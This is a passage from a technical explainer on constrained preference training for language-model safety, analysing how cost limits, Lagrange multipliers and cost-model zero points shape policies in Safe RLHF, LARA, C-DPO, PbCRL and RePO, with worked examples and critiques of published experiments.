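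Neither a margin nor dominance shows whether the final policy is safe enough. If the reference policy always gave the burglary instructions, its average cost would be 2, and a policy that still gave them two times in three could satisfy a margin of 1. Similarly, a policy that halved the original Alpaca-7B's 53% rate of unsafe responses would still give an unsafe answer more than a quarter of the time. If the reference policy already refuses every time, on the other hand, no policy can meet a positive margin. The developer therefore has to know how safe the reference policy is. Comparisons between its responses can't establish that, but somebody could label a sample of them.

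## How does moving the cost limit change the trained policy?

Even with a well-placed zero point, the developer has to choose the cost limit b. For language models, a short formula gives the best policy under any limit, so the developer can predict much of the effect of that choice. An error in the zero point shifts the effective limit, so the same formula also shows how that error changes the policy's responses.

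### The best policy under a limit

With the usual penalty for drifting from the reference policy, π_ref, the full problem is

maximise E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[C] ≤ b

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the drift. It is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's own responses, which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. With the weight λ in place of the constraint, this becomes

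maximise E[R − λC] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

For a fixed λ, the best policy is

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y)) / β) / Z_λ(x)

This is the earlier formula for reward maximisation with R − λC in place of R. Chittepu and colleagues prove it in their paper on Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), the method that steers a language model without retraining it. Take the logarithm of the formula, average it over the responses of any policy π to one prompt, and rearrange:

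E_π[R − λC] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z_λ − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The developer wants to maximise the left side. On the right, the first term is the same for every policy, and the second lowers the total unless π is π_λ, so no other policy can do as well as π_λ.

The limit b then determines λ. If λ rises by a small amount δ, the average cost falls by about δ · Var(C) / β, where Var(C) is the variance in cost among the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Variance is never negative, so a higher λ never raises the average cost. A developer can therefore search for the λ at which the average cost equals b, provided some policy has an average cost below b.

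### What a tighter limit costs

In the locked-door example, the refusal, the careful answer and the harmful answer have rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and costs of −2, −1 and 2. Suppose the reference policy gives each of them a third of the time and β is 1:

| Cost limit b | λ | Refusal | Careful answer | Harmful answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4% | 11% | 84% | 2.65 |
| 0 | 0.61 | 24% | 35% | 41% | 1.59 |
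| −1 | 1.02 | 43% | 42% | 14% | 0.86 |
| −1.5 | 1.48 | 60% | 37% | 3% | 0.47 |

Lowering the limit from 0 to −1.5 nearly eliminates the harmful answer, but refusals replace almost all of it. The careful answer, which the developer probably wanted, gains only two percentage points.

The drift penalty is partly responsible, because it pulls the policy back towards equal thirds. With β = 0.1 and a limit of −1, the policy would give the careful answer 87% of the time, the refusal 9% and the harmful answer 3%. Two developers with the same cost model and the same limit can therefore end up with quite different policies if they use different values of β.

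Economists would call λ a *shadow price*. It is how much reward, after subtracting the drift penalty, the best policy loses per unit of tightening in the limit. At b = 0, λ is 0.61, so lowering the limit by 0.1 reduces the penalized reward by about 0.06. At b = −1.5, the same change reduces it by about 0.16. The loss is small at first because the policy can give up its most harmful responses, and it grows once most of the remaining responses are already fairly safe.

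A Lagrange multiplier of zero means that the limit does not constrain the policy. Without a limit, the policy in the example has an average cost of 1.49, so training with a limit of 1.5 or 10 gives the same result as training with no limit.

At the other end, the lowest possible average cost is −2, which requires refusing every time. The closer the limit comes to −2, the faster λ grows. A limit of −1.9 requires a λ of 3.2, and −1.99 requires 5.6. No finite λ reaches −2, because the formula always gives the other two answers some probability. Below −2 the problem is infeasible, and λ never converges.

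The value of λ also depends on the scale of the costs. Doubling every cost in the example halves λ at b = 0 and leaves the policy unchanged. So a developer whose experiment has a λ of 17 doesn't necessarily care more about safety than one whose experiment has a λ of 0.4.

### A misplaced zero is a changed limit

Suppose the cost model overestimates every cost by 1, so that the three answers appear to cost −1, 0 and 3. Like any constant added to the costs, this error affects only the value at which λ settles. The developer's limit of 0 on the measured average becomes a limit of −1 on the true average. Training therefore produces the policy in the b = −1 row of the table, where λ is 1.02 and the policy refuses 43% of the time and gives the harmful answer 14% of the time. If the model instead underestimates every cost by 1, λ settles at 0.26 and the policy gives the harmful answer 70% of the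 time.

Because a misplaced zero is equivalent to a changed limit, a developer who adjusts b until people are satisfied with the policy's responses also corrects for a misplaced zero, perhaps without knowing it. The resulting limit, such as −3, is meaningful only for the cost model used in training.

The correction is more fragile when the error differs between prompts. A constraint on the average cost is shifted by the average error, which depends on the mix of prompts in the training set, so changing the mix would change the effective limit even if b and the cost model stayed the same. If a cost model overestimates cost by 2 on dangerous prompts and is accurate on the rest, the effective limit is 1 lower when half the prompts are dangerous and 0.2 lower when a tenth are.

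### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* is the best-known case of a developer tightening the limit. Dai and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model in three rounds:

| Round | Cost limit b | Starting λ | Learning rate for λ (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 |

They adjusted λ through its logarithm, using a moving average of recent costs for E[C]:

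ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (E[C] − b)

With α = 0.01 and λ = 1, an average cost 2 points above the limit raises λ by about 2% per update. The logarithm keeps λ above zero, so the constraint can weaken but never disappear. The extra λ on the right makes λ change slowly when it is small. At λ = 0.1, the same violation raises it by only 0.2%.

Over the three rounds, the share of responses that raters flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% for the original Alpaca-7B to 2.45%. In human evaluations, the final policy's Elo score rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

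These improvements are large, but they are weak evidence about the effect of the limit itself. With everything else fixed, a tighter limit cannot raise the best score a policy can reach, so the gain in helpfulness must have come from other parts of the training. Many of those parts changed between rounds, including the prompts, the preference data, and the reward and cost models. From the second round on, the reference policy was the previous round's model, so the policy could drift further from Alpaca-7B each time. The two limits of −3 applied to different cost models, so they may have differed in strictness. To isolate the effect of the limit, Dai and colleagues would have needed a comparison such as a second run of round 2 with the limit kept at 0.

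*Safe RLHF* compared the adjustable λ with fixed weights by training policies on R − νC, using the first-round data and seven values of ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. These weights applied throughout training, unlike the fixed penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, which switches off once the policy meets the limit. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies with Alpaca-7B. The two lowest and three highest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still fell short of the adjustable λ on the two qualities combined.

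This result is a little puzzling, because the formula for π_λ implies that some fixed weight leads to the same best policy as the adjustable one. The right weight may lie between the values tested. Training also stops well short of the theoretical optimum, and a λ that is high early on and lower later may produce a better policy by that point. The result could also simply come from a difference in scaling. Safe RLHF divides its combined score by 1 + λ, but the fixed-weight score, as the paper defines it, has no such division. At ν = 100 that score would be so large that the drift penalty hardly matters. The experiment is good evidence that adjusting λ is a convenient way to find a reasonable balance, but it doesn't show that a well-chosen fixed weight would be worse.

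### Changing only the limit

The eight models that Huang and colleagues trained come much closer to a controlled experiment. All eight started from the same version of Alpaca-7B and used the same data, reward model and cost model. Only the required fall in average cost differed, and with it λ:

| Required fall in average cost | λ | Measured fall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.4 | 0.10 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
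| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 2.8 | 0.75 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 3.5 | 0.90 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 4.2 | 1.13 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 4.5 | 1.25 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 5.4 | 2.00 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

The predictions behind each λ came from 128 responses by the reference policy to each of 1,000 prompts, reweighted by exp((R − λC) / β). Six of the eight predictions lie within the measured interval, although the last is right at its edge. In the other two cases, the trained model was slightly safer than predicted.

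As in the locked-door example, each further reduction in cost took a larger increase in λ. Moving λ from 0.10 to 0.35 lowered the average cost by about 1.5, while moving it from 1.25 to 2.00, a step three times as large, lowered it by only 0.85. Both the reward model and GPT-4-turbo also rated models with a higher λ as less helpful.

The main weakness is that the same Beaver cost model both guided the training and measured the result. GPT-4-turbo, which had no part in the training, also tended to judge the models with a higher λ safer, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain. It is much less certain that human raters would see an improvement as large as the 2.8-point fall in the cost model's score suggests.

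Most other work on constrained preference training holds the limit at 0 and studies how to reach it efficiently. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) propose C-DPO in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. For a given λ, C-DPO scores the two responses in each pair with existing reward and cost models, draws a new preference between them from the Bradley-Terry model with R − λC as the score, and trains the policy on the new preferences with DPO. It then raises or lowers λ according to the average cost and repeats.

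Their experiment used Llama-2-7B and a limit of 0, but reports results for two values of λ. This is nearly as useful as two limits, because the best policy for a given λ is also the best policy for a limit equal to its own average cost. They measured the policies on 2,000 prompts from *BeaverTails*:

| Policy | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1.78 | 10.63 |
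| DPO on helpfulness alone | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Safe RLHF, round 1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |

With λ = 0.4 the policy just meets the limit, and Liu and colleagues consider it the best of the group for that reason. With λ = 1 it goes far below the limit and loses 1.36 points of reward. Whether that is a bad trade depends on what an average cost of 0 means. Individual costs at λ = 0.4 had a standard deviation of 16.7, so the costs of many responses must have been well above zero.

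The reward also fell by less than the theory suggests. With λ between 0.4 and 1, lowering the average cost by 8.9 points should reduce the reward, net of the drift penalty, by at least 3.6 points. Either the λ = 1 policy drifted much further from its starting point, which the table doesn't measure, or training didn't find the best policy for each λ. The Safe RLHF policy isn't directly comparable either, because it started from a different model.

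A later method, by Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, sets the limit to 0 "for simplicity". It rearranges the formula for π_λ to express the cost in terms of the reward and the policy:

C(x, y) = (1/λ) · [R(x, y) − β · log(π_λ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − β · log Z_λ(x)]

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula for harm comparisons cancels the last term, as in ordinary DPO. A policy already trained on helpfulness supplies the differences in reward, so the developer trains two models instead of the three that Safe RLHF needs. This saves memory, but the developer still needs a value for λ. Du and colleagues criticise an earlier method for requiring the developer to know the right λ in advance, because its guarantee weakens as the chosen λ moves away from the right one, with no bound on how much.

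### Changing the limit without retraining

Huang and colleagues needed about 15 hours on one graphics processor to train each model, so trying eight limits took several days of computing. Applying the limit while the model generates text avoids training a new model for each limit. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs (2025)* does this with one or more thresholds, but notes that generation leaves too little computing time to find λ by repeated adjustment.

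LARA leaves the model's weights unchanged and finds λ before the model answers new prompts. Chittepu and colleagues generated 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts and searched for the λ that would bring the average cost down to the limit. They repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and chose a λ near the top of the resulting range as a precaution. For each new prompt, the model generates 20 responses and returns the one with the highest R − λC.

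For Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, they varied the limit and nothing else:

| Cost limit b | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | Infeasible | – |

All three cases from the theory appear here. The first two limits are slack, because choosing the most helpful of the 20 responses gives an average cost of −3.50. For limits between −3.5 and −4.25, the average cost stays about 0.13 below the limit, perhaps because λ was chosen cautiously. At −4.5 the required λ rises sharply, and at −5 no λ is high enough to meet the limit.

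Here, "infeasible" means only that LARA cannot meet the limit. LARA can only choose among responses the model writes, so it cannot meet a limit if even the least harmful of 20 responses is too harmful on average. Retraining could make rare safe responses common and might well meet the same limit.

Chittepu and colleagues set the limits in the main experiments, −4 for Llama and 0.8 for the similarly sized Qwen-2.5-3B, based on each model's average cost before steering. Llama got a stricter limit because its cost was already low, and Qwen got a looser one because its cost was higher. They describe training the cost model on comparisons alone, which leaves its zero point arbitrary. The limits therefore work as improvements over a starting point, much like the margins in Huang and colleagues' constraint, and neither number indicates how much harm is acceptable.

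The effect of these limits is also unclear when measured by anything other than the cost model. On 1,024 test prompts, the unified Beaver cost model rated Llama's responses as highly harmful at λ = 0 and much less harmful at the calibrated value of 0.6. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly differed between λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini doesn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness well. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models, and a judge that merges them would miss a gain in one that came with a loss in the other.

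That explanation is only partly convincing. The same judge's scores did change with a higher λ in three other methods, which apply the combined score to each word fragment as the model writes. (For these methods LARA's λ is a rule of thumb, since the exact calculation would have to average over every possible continuation.) The Beaver judge is also less independent than it looks, because its training data came from the same Peking University labelling project as the comparisons used for LARA's cost model. In the limit sweep, the average cost fell by only about one point from the loosest limit to the tightest feasible one, and a change that small may be hard for an outside judge to detect. Having people label the safety of the responses at each limit would show whether the change matters.

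## Why can a policy meet its cost limit and still give unsafe responses?

Suppose a policy gives nine responses with a cost of −3 and one with a cost of 20. The average cost is −0.7, so the policy meets a limit of 0, although raters would almost certainly label the tenth response unsafe. The zero point may be exactly right, since it puts all ten responses on the correct side. The policy still meets the limit because the constraint applies to the average, where safe responses can make up for unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

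### How safe responses pay for unsafe ones

Under Safe RLHF's model, a response with a cost of −3 has a 5% chance of an unsafe label, and one with a cost of −10 has almost none. Going from −3 to −10 therefore makes the response only a little safer, but it lowers the sum of the costs by 7. The policy can then give more harmful responses to other prompts, raising their costs by up to 7 in total, and still meet the same limit.

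A short calculation shows how much harm an average allows. If no response costs less than −M, then C + M is never negative, and its average is at most b + M. Each response with a cost of t or more contributes at least t + M, so

share of responses with C ≥ t ≤ (b + M) / (t + M)

If the limit on average cost is 0 and each harmful response costs 5, up to 37.5% of responses can be harmful when the others cost −3 each, and up to 67% when the others cost −10. A policy can therefore give more harmful responses and still meet the limit by making its harmless responses even more harmless. Tightening the limit to −3 only reduces the maximum in the second case from 67% to 47%.

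Negative costs also offset positive ones in trained models. Peng and colleagues scored the released Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B with a Beaver cost model. The average cost was −12.5, but 9% of responses had positive costs. When they applied Safe RLHF to Llama-3.2-3B, the average was −6.9, and 23% of responses had positive costs.

Another experiment started from a model that already met the average limit even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Ordinary constrained training made it no safer, which is to be expected because the Lagrange multiplier λ falls while the limit is met.

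### When the learned average is too low

So far we have assumed that the average cost is correct. Li and colleagues, whose work on robot trajectories came up earlier, argue that a learned average can also be too low. They call their method preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL).

In many robot tasks, most runs go fairly well and a few go very badly. Li and colleagues explain that after a robot hits one obstacle, it is more likely to be in a dangerous position, so collisions come in clusters. The true costs therefore have a heavy right tail, with a few very high-cost runs contributing a lot to the average. Li and colleagues claim that cost models trained with the Bradley-Terry formula produce a more symmetric distribution, which understates the costs of these runs.

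A policy could break the true limit and still pass, even if the cost model ranks every pair of runs correctly and puts every run on the correct side of zero. Suppose the limit is an average of 20 collisions per run. Nine runs have 10 collisions each and one has 150, so the true average is 24 and the policy breaks the limit. If the cost model gives each of the nine runs a cost of −1 and the bad run a cost of 6, the average cost is −0.3, which is below zero, so the policy passes. The bad run would need a cost of 13 to keep the true proportions, because it is 130 collisions over the limit while the others are each 10 under.

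However, the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require costs to be symmetric. Its logistic curve describes the randomness in a single verdict, not the spread of costs across trajectories. With enough comparisons, noisy raters would reveal the differences in cost even in the tail. But the main robot experiments used simulated raters who made no mistakes, so their verdicts reveal only the order of the costs. Both the true and learned costs are sums over steps, which narrows the possibilities somewhat. Beyond that, the size of the tail depends on how the network trains. Once an unsafe run has a learned cost of 5, the sign loss pushes that cost up with less than 1% of its maximum force.

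### The dead zone

PbCRL keeps the ranking loss and changes the sign loss for unsafe trajectories:

- for a trajectory labelled safe: −log σ(−C)
- for a trajectory labelled unsafe: −log σ(C − δ)

With δ = 0, this is the sign loss from *Safe RLHF*. With δ = 1, the loss in effect compares an unsafe trajectory with an imagined one whose cost is 1 instead of 0. The range between 0 and δ is the "dead zone". An unsafe trajectory with a cost of 0.5 already has the correct sign, but changing δ from 0 to 1 raises its loss from 0.47 to 0.97, so training pushes its cost further up.

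Li and colleagues prove that this push accumulates. Treat the cost of one unsafe trajectory as a number that training can adjust freely, with a step size η. The ordinary loss and the dead-zone loss update it as follows:

ordinary: C ← C + η(1 − σ(C))

dead zone: C ← C + η(1 − σ(C − δ))

The dead-zone step is always larger. If both versions start from the same cost and η is below 4, the dead-zone cost is higher after every step. By a corollary, the dead zone gives the learned costs a heavier right tail, meaning that more of them exceed any given positive value.

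That is a weak sense of "heavier tail", because moving all the unsafe costs up by the same amount would satisfy it too. In fact, the proof's own assumptions limit the effect to roughly such a move. Let u = C − δ. The dead-zone update then becomes

u ← u + η(1 − σ(u))

which is the ordinary update. So a dead-zone run behaves like an ordinary run that starts δ lower and has δ added back at the end. Two ordinary runs that start δ apart keep their order but draw closer together, because the lower cost gets the stronger push. The dead zone therefore raises an unsafe cost by something between 0 and δ, and never by more than δ.

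An increase of less than δ can't turn a symmetric distribution into a heavy-tailed one. In the invented example, a dead zone of 1 would raise the bad run's cost from 6 to at most 7, and the average would still be negative. The proof also leaves out the ranking loss and the use of one network to score all trajectories, either of which could change the result in practice. It shows that unsafe trajectories get higher costs, but experiments have to test whether the distribution takes on the right shape.

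If the dead zone adds at most δ to the cost of each unsafe trajectory and nothing to the safe ones, the average cost rises by at most δ times the violation rate. The effect is much like that of a cost limit that gets stricter when more trajectories are unsafe.

With human raters, the margin δ would also move the zero point. When raters disagree about a trajectory, safe labels push its cost down as strongly as they would without the margin, but unsafe labels push it up more strongly. With δ = 1, the two effects cancel at a cost of zero when 41% of raters call the trajectory unsafe, instead of 50%.

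### Results on simulated robots

The main tests use Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In Goal, a robot has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. In Push it has to move a box to a target, and in Button it has to press the correct button while some obstacles move around. Each collision costs 1, and each run lasts 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with Safe RLHF's cost-learning method (the "standard loss" below), with RLSF, the method that copies a segment's safety label to all its steps, and with a policy trained on the true costs. The table gives true average costs over five training runs, with average reward in brackets:

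| Task and limit | True costs known | PbCRL | Standard loss | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) |

PbCRL came closest to the limit without exceeding it. It lost very little reward on Goal and Button, but on Push its reward was a third lower than that of the policy trained on true costs, which had nearly the same average cost. On three running and walking tasks with a limit of 5, PbCRL's costs were 4.6 to 4.9. With the standard loss, costs exceeded the limit on two of the three tasks, by less than one point each time.

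A policy can meet the limit on its learned cost and still exceed the limit on its true cost. On Goal, the policy trained with the standard loss had an average learned cost of 0.12, almost exactly at the limit of 0, but its true cost was 35% too high. On Button, its average learned cost was −0.51, which is within the limit, but its true cost was 27% too high. The cost model's accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. On Button, the standard model was slightly more accurate than PbCRL's, at 82% against 80%.

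RLSF made the opposite mistake and overestimated the cost. On Goal, its learned cost was 89.5 when the true cost was 8.2, and the resulting policy hardly did the task. Li and colleagues attribute this to the length of the labelled segments, so the comparison is a poor guide to how RLSF would perform with short segments.

The choice of limits doesn't explain the advantage over the standard loss. With a limit of 20 on every task, PbCRL's true cost was 20.7 on Push and 19.1 on Button, compared with 28.2 and 25.7 for the standard loss. At that limit, though, even the policy trained on true costs achieved little on these two tasks.

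### Is the tail really the reason?

To test their explanation, Li and colleagues measured the 2-Wasserstein distance between each learned cost distribution and the true one. This distance reflects how much one distribution would have to be moved to match the other. On Goal, it was 16.8 for PbCRL, 42.7 for the standard loss and 68.1 for RLSF. The order was the same on Push and Button, and methods with a smaller distance also ended closer to the limit.

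The explanation fits a driving task less well. On a simulated highway with a blocked road, the distances were nearly identical, at 5.9 for PbCRL and 6.0 for the standard loss. Yet the policy trained with the standard loss exceeded the limit of 0.1, while PbCRL stayed below it at 0.07. A better match to the tail is very unlikely to be the reason for this difference. A simpler explanation, that the dead zone raises unsafe costs and so tightens the constraint, fits both cases.

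Changing the size of the dead zone points the same way:

| Dead zone δ | Goal: true cost (limit 20) | Goal: reward | Goal: distance | Push: true cost (limit 35) | Push: reward | Push: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.1 | 24.6 | 38.9 | 42.5 | 4.2 | 36.1 |
| 0.1 | 27.5 | 24.8 | 33.5 | 40.3 | 3.8 | 35.8 |
| 1 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 16.8 | 34.9 | 3.2 | 20.3 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 29.1 | 30.9 | 3.0 | 23.6 |

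Each increase in δ lowers the true cost and usually lowers the reward too, as tightening the cost limit does. The distance is smallest at δ = 1, which supports the claim about the shape of the distribution. But the distance and the true cost are available only in a simulator, so a developer relying on human raters could not use them to choose δ = 1.

If the dead zone works like a tighter limit, lowering the limit by hand should have much the same effect. Li and colleagues tested this on Goal by training with the standard loss and limits of 20, 18, 15 and 10. The true cost fell, but they found the balance between reward and safety worse than PbCRL's. They argue that lowering the limit only shifts the distribution and leaves its shape wrong. They also note that a developer who learns the limit from labels doesn't know how far to lower it. Both points are fair, though a developer has almost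 the same problem when choosing δ.

### Fresh labels and cost variance

PbCRL can adjust δ without the true costs. During policy training, raters label a small batch of new trajectories. If the share they label unsafe differs from the share with positive learned costs, the algorithm adjusts δ to reduce the gap and retrains the cost model on the new labels. The simulated raters received 18,000 queries before policy training and 2,000 during it.

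Without those 2,000, the policy's true cost was 22.7 on Goal, above the limit of 20, and 37.5 on Push, above the limit of 35. The dead zone alone still did better than the standard loss, but it did not keep the policy within the limit. The final results also depended heavily on the initial δ (see the table), so the later adjustments evidently didn't fully correct a poor starting value.

The remaining part of the loss rewards the cost model for giving different trajectories different costs:

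−ζ · Var(C) / H

Var(C) is the variance of the learned costs in a batch, H measures how evenly the comparison verdicts are divided, and ζ is a weight. Li and colleagues show that higher variance raises the largest possible size of the policy's training signal. Higher variance doesn't guarantee a larger signal, and multiplying every cost by 2 would raise the variance without adding any information.

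In the experiments, this term affected training speed and reward more than the final cost. On Goal, removing it left the final true cost almost unchanged (18.4 instead of 18.5) but lowered the reward from 23.4 to 20.7. Halfway through training, the cost was 24.8 without the term and 18.4 with it. With ten times the chosen weight, training became unstable and the reward dropped to 6.5.

### What the simulated raters already knew

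The simulated raters used the true costs to label a run on Goal safe if its cost was at most 20 and unsafe otherwise, so every safety label was already based on the limit that PbCRL was supposed to find. The experiments show that a cost model can recover a sharp limit from many consistent labels, and that the usual loss recovers it less well, but they don't show that human labels reflect such a limit.

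In these experiments, 20 is both the cost threshold that separates safe runs from unsafe ones and the limit on the average cost. A human rater watching a robot, however, might call a run unsafe if it has even one serious collision, while accepting that such runs will happen occasionally. The rater's labels would only classify individual runs, so someone would still have to set the limit on the average.

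Human raters also make mistakes, which Li and colleagues simulated by making some of the comparisons wrong. On Goal, 10% noise raised PbCRL's distance from the true distribution from 16.8 to 36.8, still better than the standard loss at 60.1. At 30% noise, PbCRL was slightly worse than the standard loss, at 82.8 against 79.6.

The one experiment with human judgments used the Safe RLHF data and Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses. PbCRL won 82.1% of its harmlessness comparisons and Safe RLHF won 76.5%, though their average costs were almost the same, at −3.03 and −2.97. Li and colleagues call this experiment preliminary. It had no true cost to compare these averages against, so it can't show whether either was too low.

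### Penalising each unsafe response

A perfectly estimated average would still allow compensation. To prevent it, Peng and colleagues ask for a cost of at most 0 on every response. Their method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces negative costs with zero before averaging:

maximise E[R] − λ · E[max(0, C)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

For the ten responses at the start of this section, the average of max(0, C) is 2, so the policy is penalized even though its average cost is −0.7. The fixed penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* looks similar, but it averages the costs first and then penalizes only the excess over the limit, so it would be zero here.

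The weight λ also behaves differently, rising after each batch in proportion to the average of max(0, C) and never falling. If λ could grow without limit, any lasting violation would eventually outweigh any reward, and Peng and colleagues prove that the problem is then equivalent to requiring every response to be safe. In practice they cap λ to keep training manageable, so a response's helpfulness can still outweigh a small violation.

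In the locked-door example, this changes what replaces the harmful answer. With β = 1 and the same reference policy as before:

| Constraint | Refusal | Careful answer | Harmful answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most −1.5 | 60% | 37% | 3% | 0.47 |
| Penalty on positive costs, λ = 2.55 | 26% | 71% | 3% | 0.80 |

Both policies give the harmful answer at the same low rate. A limit on the average cost also rewards the policy for replacing a safe answer with a safer one, in this case a refusal. The rectified penalty treats costs of −1 and −2 the same, so the choice between answers with those costs depends on their reward.

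The training algorithm follows the same idea. It splits each batch by the sign of the cost, trains on reward alone for the safe responses, and trains on reward minus λ times cost for the unsafe ones. Peng and colleagues compared it with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which applies DPO to safety and helpfulness one after the other:

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Cost at most 0 | Safe according to GPT-4 |
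|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

RePO was the safest on every measure and lost no helpfulness according to the reward model. SACPO gained more reward on Llama, but its policy was barely safer than the starting model. The Llama comparison is cleaner because other groups had already trained and released the Safe RLHF and SACPO versions of Alpaca.

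GPT-4's lower figures come from a largely different set of prompts, so they don't directly contradict the cost model's. But GPT-4 rated more than a quarter of RePO's responses to those prompts unsafe, so the method did not achieve its aim of being safe on every response.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from preventing safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones. RePO gives safe responses no credit for becoming safer, yet its policies had the lowest average costs of all. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectified penalty, but the two methods also update the penalty weight λ differently. RePO's λ never falls, which puts more pressure on cost throughout training and could alone have made its policies safer. A better test would tighten Safe RLHF's cost limit until both policies had the same average cost, then count the unsafe responses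 from each.

### Forbidding unsafe responses

If the rule really has no exceptions, the best policy has a simple form. It is the usual formula for reward maximisation with every unsafe response removed:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x) if y is safe, and 0 if y is unsafe

Here Z(x) sums over only the safe responses. In the locked-door example, the policy refuses 27% of the time and gives the careful answer 73% of the time, for an average reward of 0.73. The formula requires the reference policy to give at least one safe response to every prompt.

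The formula uses only whether a response is safe or unsafe, not its cost. Safety labels and helpfulness comparisons are therefore enough to train such a policy, without a reward model, a cost model or a Lagrange multiplier. A developer can adapt DPO to the formula by changing the comparisons. If both responses in a pair are safe, the developer keeps the helpfulness comparison. If only one is safe, the developer marks it as preferred, regardless of helpfulness. If both are unsafe, the developer discards the pair, because the best policy gives neither response, so their order makes no difference.

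How much helpfulness the policy loses depends on how useful the answers just past the safety boundary are. An answer that raters narrowly label unsafe is ruled out even if it is far more useful than any safe one, whereas a limit on average cost could allow it occasionally. Labelling errors can also reduce helpfulness, because if raters wrongly labelled the careful answer unsafe, the policy could only refuse.

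If a cost model supplies the verdicts, errors in its zero point also affect the two rules differently. Adding any constant to the costs shifts a limit on the average. Under the strict rule, a constant between −2 and +1 changes nothing in the locked-door example, because the careful answer stays at or below zero and the harmful one stays above it. An error of +1.5 would rule out the careful answer, and an error of −2.5 would allow the burglary instructions. Small errors therefore affect the strict rule less when few responses lie near zero, but an error large enough to move a response across zero abruptly changes whether that response is allowed.

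### How unsafe is unsafe?

A safe-or-unsafe verdict leaves out how harmful an unsafe response is. This wouldn't matter if the policy never gave one, but RePO's results show how far trained policies are from that, so it does matter which violations remain. Take two invented policies:

| Policy | Unsafe responses | Cost of each | Average of max(0, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| B | 1% | 20 | 0.20 |

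B is ten times safer by violation rate but four times more harmful by the rectified average. Training on safety labels alone does not favor a rude remark over instructions for a weapon, and discarding pairs of unsafe responses removes the comparisons that would have shown which is worse.

The rectified average keeps this information, but it depends on the size of the largest costs. PbCRL's experiments show that a cost model can rank and classify trajectories well while getting the average wrong. If B's responses should have had a cost of 60, its rectified average would be 0.6. Comparisons with much milder responses would hardly reveal the mistake.

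Graded labels like those in *PKU-SafeRLHF* could avoid some of this. A developer could set one limit on the share of unsafe responses and a much lower one on the share of severe ones, say 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Each limit counts responses instead of adding up their costs, so an extremely safe answer couldn't offset a severe one. Checking the lower limit would take very many labelled responses, and an automatic classifier like the one from *PKU-SafeRLHF* would miss many of the severe ones.

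## How can a learned threshold be checked, and does it hold as the policy changes?

A developer who has trained a policy under a cost limit has to check whether the policy's average cost, as scored by the cost model, is below the limit on held-out prompts. The developer also has to check whether the cost model's zero point is where people would draw the line between safe and unsafe. Only the second check needs people to label responses.

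### A statistical test of the limit

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) builds the first check into training. Its method, HC-RLHF, returns a policy only if the policy passes a safety test. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the original model.

The method first splits the prompts into a training set and a test set. The policy then trains under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

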